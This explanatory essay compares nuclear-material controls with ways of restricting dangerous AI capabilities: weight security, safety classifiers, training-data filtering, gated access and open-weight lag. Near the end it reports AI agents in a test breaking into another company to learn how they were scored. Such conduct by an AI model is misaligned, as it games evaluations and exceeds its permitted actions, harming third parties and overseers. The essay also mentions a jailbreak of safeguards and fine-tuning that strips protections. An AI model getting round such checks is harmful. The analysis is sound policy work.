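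Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may eventually be less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials." He would then consider more aggressive measures, which he doesn't describe. American nuclear policy instead became looser, moving from a government monopoly in 1946 to licensed private reactors in 1954. That change was easier to correct because the government still knew where nearly all the plutonium was. If the government tightens AI rules only after a dangerous open-weight model is released, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

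## Can dangerous capabilities be separated from a general AI model?

To control a few AI capabilities strictly and leave the rest alone, a government needs something in AI that it can control the way it controls plutonium. It could try a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), the dangerous knowledge the model learns in training, or the chips used to train it. All three are harder to control than plutonium.

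AI companies can still separate some dangerous capabilities from the rest of a model. This is easiest for nuclear weapons, harder for biology and hardest for cyberattacks. Most methods for doing this stop working once anyone can download the model.

### Six features of bomb material

Plutonium and HEU have six features that make them practical to control. The table compares them with their possible counterparts in AI.

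| Feature | Plutonium and HEU | Model weights | Dangerous knowledge | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Only while the developer keeps them private | Seldom, since much of it is in print | Yes |
| Hard to make | Yes | Yes at the frontier, but easier every year | Hard to discover, easy to repeat | Yes |
| Countable | By the gram | Not after a leak | No | Yes |
| Detectable | Yes, though HEU gives off little radiation | No | No | Large data centers are, single chips aren't |
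| Impossible to copy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Little needed by civilians in its dangerous form | Yes | No | True of bomb design, not of biology or computer security | No |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Its size gives the developer some protection as long as the weights stay on the company's own servers. If the company limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy the file, and someone might notice in that time. This is about the closest equivalent to the alarms and inventories at a plutonium plant, though nobody can count the copies after a theft.

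Chips are the closest match, because they are physical objects that few factories can make and that can evidently be counted, at least roughly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

An inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring its uranium-235 content, but no measurement of a chip will show whether its owner plans to train a math tutor or a hacking tool. Chip controls also do little about models that already exist, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip match the best models within a year. So chip controls can affect who trains the next frontier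 model, but they are a clumsy way to restrict a particular capability.

### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

The United States has tried to control nuclear knowledge as well as nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it until officials declassify it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret." In 2001 the Energy Department applied it to parts of the laser enrichment process that GE Hitachi later hoped to use, although a private Australian firm had developed the process.

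Taken literally, the definition covers power reactors as well as bombs. Officials initially kept everything about both secret. Starting in the 1950s, they separated the two by declassifying most of what reactor builders needed while keeping weapon design and much of enrichment secret. AI developers instead train a model on much of the public internet and then have to find the dangerous part.

The doctrine's main test in court came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had pieced the account together from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication and wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for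 us all."

While the magazine appealed, a researcher found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that set out similar ideas. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

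People with no access to classified information had needed only about six months to work out what was being kept secret. Yet no country or group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with Morland's help. Anyone who tried would first have needed a working fission bomb, and therefore plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling those materials made the failure of secrecy tolerable.

The case is only a partial guide to AI, because a capable model, unlike a magazine article, can answer questions. It can explain a step the reader didn't understand and find mistakes in his calculations, which makes it more dangerous than the same facts in print.

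By objecting to particular passages in court, the government also suggested to everyone which ones were accurate. Any official who tells an AI company what its models must not output faces the same problem.

### A classifier for nuclear questions

In 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and Anthropic described a way around this difficulty. After testing Anthropic's Claude models for a year, the agency listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company.

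Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The company couldn't hand its users' conversations to a national-security agency, so it tested the classifier on artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

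The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% correctly. These figures reveal roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. Since the classifier raised no false alarms, all of its errors were dangerous prompts that it missed. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then

$$h \times (1 - 0.948) = 1 - 0.962, \quad \text{so} \quad h \approx 0.73$$

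A test of 300 prompts would therefore have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that gets all 80 right could still wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless prompts overall. Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts, all classified correctly, to show with reasonable confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

Anthropic called these results preliminary, and the classifier raised false alarms when the company ran it on a portion of real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's testing team, who were deliberately sending suspicious prompts and didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the company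 can't know how many real attempts the classifier has missed.

### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that users send a billion queries and that 100 of them are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of the dangerous queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \ \text{dangerous queries caught}$$

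$$999{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \ \text{false alarms}$$

About one alarm in 10,500 is real. A reviewer who spent a minute on each alarm would need more than eight years of full-time work to check them all.

A second filter that clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones would leave about 10,000 false alarms and 90 dangerous queries, which the reviewer could get through in a little over four weeks. This assumes that the second filter doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Anthropic's second system looks at several conversations together, which helps it avoid repeating the first system's mistakes.

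A million false alarms would be intolerable if the company reported every one to the police, but they matter much less if the user just gets a more cautious answer, since that would affect only one query in a thousand. Anthropic chose something like the milder response for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. When the safeguards detect a sensitive topic, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set the safeguards conservatively and that they are triggered in less than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones.

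Two months later the company had to loosen the biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. Users would see fewer switches when they asked about symptoms or lab results, or studied biology for a class. Nearly everything the example's filter flags is harmless too, so a cut that large doesn't prove that the original filter was unusually crude.

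The five dangerous queries the filter misses in the example are also a problem, but a smaller one when the user would still need something scarce, such as plutonium.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A classifier restricts access to dangerous knowledge but leaves it in the model. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant documents from the training data. This resembles using the "denatured" reactor fuel that the Acheson-Lilienthal board favored because it was unsuitable for bombs.

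O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the models were trained on all of the text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms common in writing about biological threats. The strictest version removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, an AI system checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

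The team then gave the models a public test of "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts related to biological weapons that aren't dangerous in themselves. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team removed questions that other models had answered correctly from the choices alone, and wrote a harder version that didn't show the choices together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

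Developers added earlier safeguards for open-weight models after training, and a small amount of further training could usually undo them, sometimes by accident. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology text, and the models still didn't recover the knowledge of an unfiltered model. By this measure, they were more than ten times as resistant to further training as models with the best safeguards added after training.

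They concede that 300 million tokens isn't much for a determined group. They think good text would be harder to get than computing power, since the public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much a group would need to spend on material that was actually dangerous. Reactor fuel has a similar weakness because its owner can enrich it further, but that takes a plant that other governments may notice. Retraining a model takes much less equipment.

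The method has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, and none of the defenses the team tested, alone or combined, withstood every attack it tried. The models were also small and couldn't hold a conversation, so the results may not carry over to the most capable ones. Size may not be an obstacle, though. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical knowledge from models of different sizes and found that filtering worked better on the larger ones.

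Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for behavior. Other teams removed toxic or otherwise harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse, perhaps because a model has to recognize harmful requests to refuse them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training data. That describes much weapons-related biology but not the ability to write good code.

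They also propose a way to provide the dangerous knowledge to people who need it. A company could train its model without that material, keep the material in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only for trusted users. This is the closest thing in AI to keeping plutonium in a vault, because the dangerous material would be stored apart from the model. It would work only if the company kept control of both the model and the database.

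### One model for two kinds of customer

Anthropic currently limits which customers can use dangerous capabilities instead of separating those capabilities from the model. In November 2026 it released a single underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organizations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos as the version without those safeguards. The two cost the same, so access to Mythos depends on verification rather than price.

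NRC material licenses work in much the same way. They allow the plant in Erwin to hold HEU, but a hobbyist may not hold the same material. Anthropic has more control than the NRC in one respect, because a Mythos customer only sends queries to a model that Anthropic can monitor and switch off, whereas the Erwin plant physically holds its uranium. But a private company decides who may use Mythos, while the NRC applies public rules that an applicant can contest.

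The restrictions fall mainly on legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 still blocked "dual-use" subjects such as virology and toxicology after the August update. Researchers who study viruses to stop them are the most likely to ask about virology. A large laboratory can apply for Mythos, but an independent scientist or a small hospital abroad may find that harder. Giving up highly enriched uranium (HEU) caused civilian users much less trouble than these restrictions cause scientists.

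Gated access can also fail, but a company can then repair it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Someone found a way past the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that took both models out of service. By July 1 they were back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

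The company could make that repair because the weights had never left its control. The classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the model, so someone who stole the weights would get the model without them. The underlying model keeps the dangerous skills in both versions, much as a country with an enrichment plant keeps a latent capability to build a bomb.

### How long the separation lasts

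Anyone who can't get Mythos can wait for an equally capable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the wait by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, because the measured lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The true lag could be longer, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

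The lag is longer for cyberattacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer and found it four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models from most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's later, larger figure doesn't mean that the gap is widening again.

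Open models are often released with weak safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. In a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Better safeguards at release would have a limited effect, because anyone who downloads a model can change it. As AISI points out, the developer of an open model permanently loses the ability to monitor its users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it.

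This openness also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to an outside company, and researchers can examine the model's inner workings. A ban on open weights would remove these benefits along with the risks, and an American ban wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who lead the field.

A delay of a few months can still be worth having. Supporters of the 2015 agreement with Iran valued keeping the country a year away from having enough HEU for a bomb, because other governments could use that time to respond. That one-year margin would have lasted as long as Iran kept to the limits, but the AI delay for any given capability ends a few months after a closed model first has it. Those months help most in cybersecurity, where defenders with early access to the best models can find and repair flaws. They help much less in biology, because developing a new vaccine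 or setting up a worldwide system for checking laboratory orders usually takes longer.

Data filtering is the only method described here that can still work after a model is openly released. That makes it the most promising for open models, but every developer would have to choose to use it for every capable model they release. A single capable open model trained without it would be enough to make the knowledge available to everyone.

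### Nuclear, biological and cyber capabilities

These methods work best where few honest users need the dangerous capability and where an attacker also needs something scarce.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs besides knowledge | Plutonium or HEU | A laboratory, biological materials and practical skill | Often just a computer |
| Who else needs the same knowledge | Weapons laboratories | Researchers in medicine and public health | Anyone who repairs software |
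| How much of the knowledge is secret | Most of the important details | Little | Little |
| Effect of leaving it out of training | Probably small, since so little of it is public | Some loss for biologists | Probably much worse coding |
| Value of a few months' delay | Small, because the material is the main obstacle | Some | Considerable |

The line between dangerous and civilian knowledge is clearest for nuclear weapons. A student of reactor engineering has to learn about fission and enrichment, but hardly anyone outside a weapons laboratory needs to know how to make a bomb work. NNSA also knows which information is secret and can check whether a filter targets it. Filtering an AI model matters least in this field because guards and inspectors already provide strong protection for nuclear material, but a classifier adds a second barrier and takes few resources.

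Biology is an intermediate case. Scientists publish most of their findings, and the same experiment can explain how a virus spreads and suggest how to make it spread faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as often as specialized AI tools, so broad restrictions would interfere with much ordinary research. But the most worrying questions concern a few specialized topics, such as making a virus more transmissible. A filter can target those topics, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

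Dangerous capabilities are much harder to separate from useful ones in cybersecurity. A programmer who understands a published software fix also understands the flaw it corrects. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 published fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. In a controlled test, the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It is hard to see how a developer could remove that ability and still have a model that maintains software well.

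Defenders also need AI's cyber capabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that AI's cyber risks began to materialize with a wave of serious software flaws made public that October. His best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs, and he thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working." If he is right, keeping the strongest models from defenders would be a serious mistake. Gated access makes sense because it can give defenders a head start without requiring anyone to separate attack from defense inside the model. But most of the world's software belongs to organizations that will never apply for access to Mythos.

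Some harm may not come from any listed topic. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that AI agents in an OpenAI test had worked together to break into another company, apparently to learn how the test was scored. No user had asked for the break-in, so a filter on users' questions would have had nothing to flag. A developer could try to withhold the hacking skills the agents needed, but the agents also had to plan, use tools and cooperate over a long task, all abilities businesses want from AI agents.

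A developer can monitor what agents do and limit the systems they can reach. But the developer can't remove planning and cooperation from a model the way it might remove facts about viruses, because the model would then be of little use. For this kind of risk, AI has no equivalent of plutonium that can be controlled separately, so someone has to judge whether the whole system is safe enough to run, as NRC engineers do with a reactor.
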